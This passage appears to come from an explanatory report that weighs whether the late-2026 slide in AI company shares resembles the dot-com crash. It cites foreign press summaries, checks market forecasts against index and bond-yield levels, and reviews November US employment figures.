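*WSJ нашла сходство между падением акций ИИ-компаний и крахом доткомов* (Шафирко, 2026), a Russian summary of Mackintosh's column, adds that cuts in AI investment could bring a repeat of the dot-com crash. *AI주 급락, 2000년 닷컴버블 붕괴와 닮았다* (부산일보, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes a similar diagnosis, in which a "mini-bubble" typified by Korean shares has burst but something bigger lies ahead. Korea's market in memory-chip shares was unusually speculative, and private investors had been buying the shares with borrowed money.

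The S&P 500 will probably miss the first half of Capital Economics' forecast, which was that it would reach 8,250 by the end of the year. It closed at 7,297 on 4 December and would have to rise by 13% in under four weeks. For the second half to come true, the index needs to fall only a further 11% by the end of 2027. Reilly may have been right that the market would fall but wrong about when, as many forecasters of past crashes were. However, an 11% fall over a year would be too common to prove that there had been a bubble.

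The investor Ruchir Sharma suggested a different trigger in September. He wrote that the bubble could pop if the yield on ten-year American government bonds "decisively" passed 5%, because large AI projects would become harder to fund. The yield reached 5.08% at the start of December and then slipped to 5.02%, so it has not passed 5% decisively. Part of the decline came from investors buying government bonds for safety as AI shares fell.

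Employment figures will help to show whether 2026 is bringing a recession like the one in 2001. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000, but unemployment fell to 4%. An economist at the bank ING, quoted by Xinhua, attributes that fall more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs. One month of slightly lower employment is not a recession, and nothing in the figures links the lost jobs to AI.
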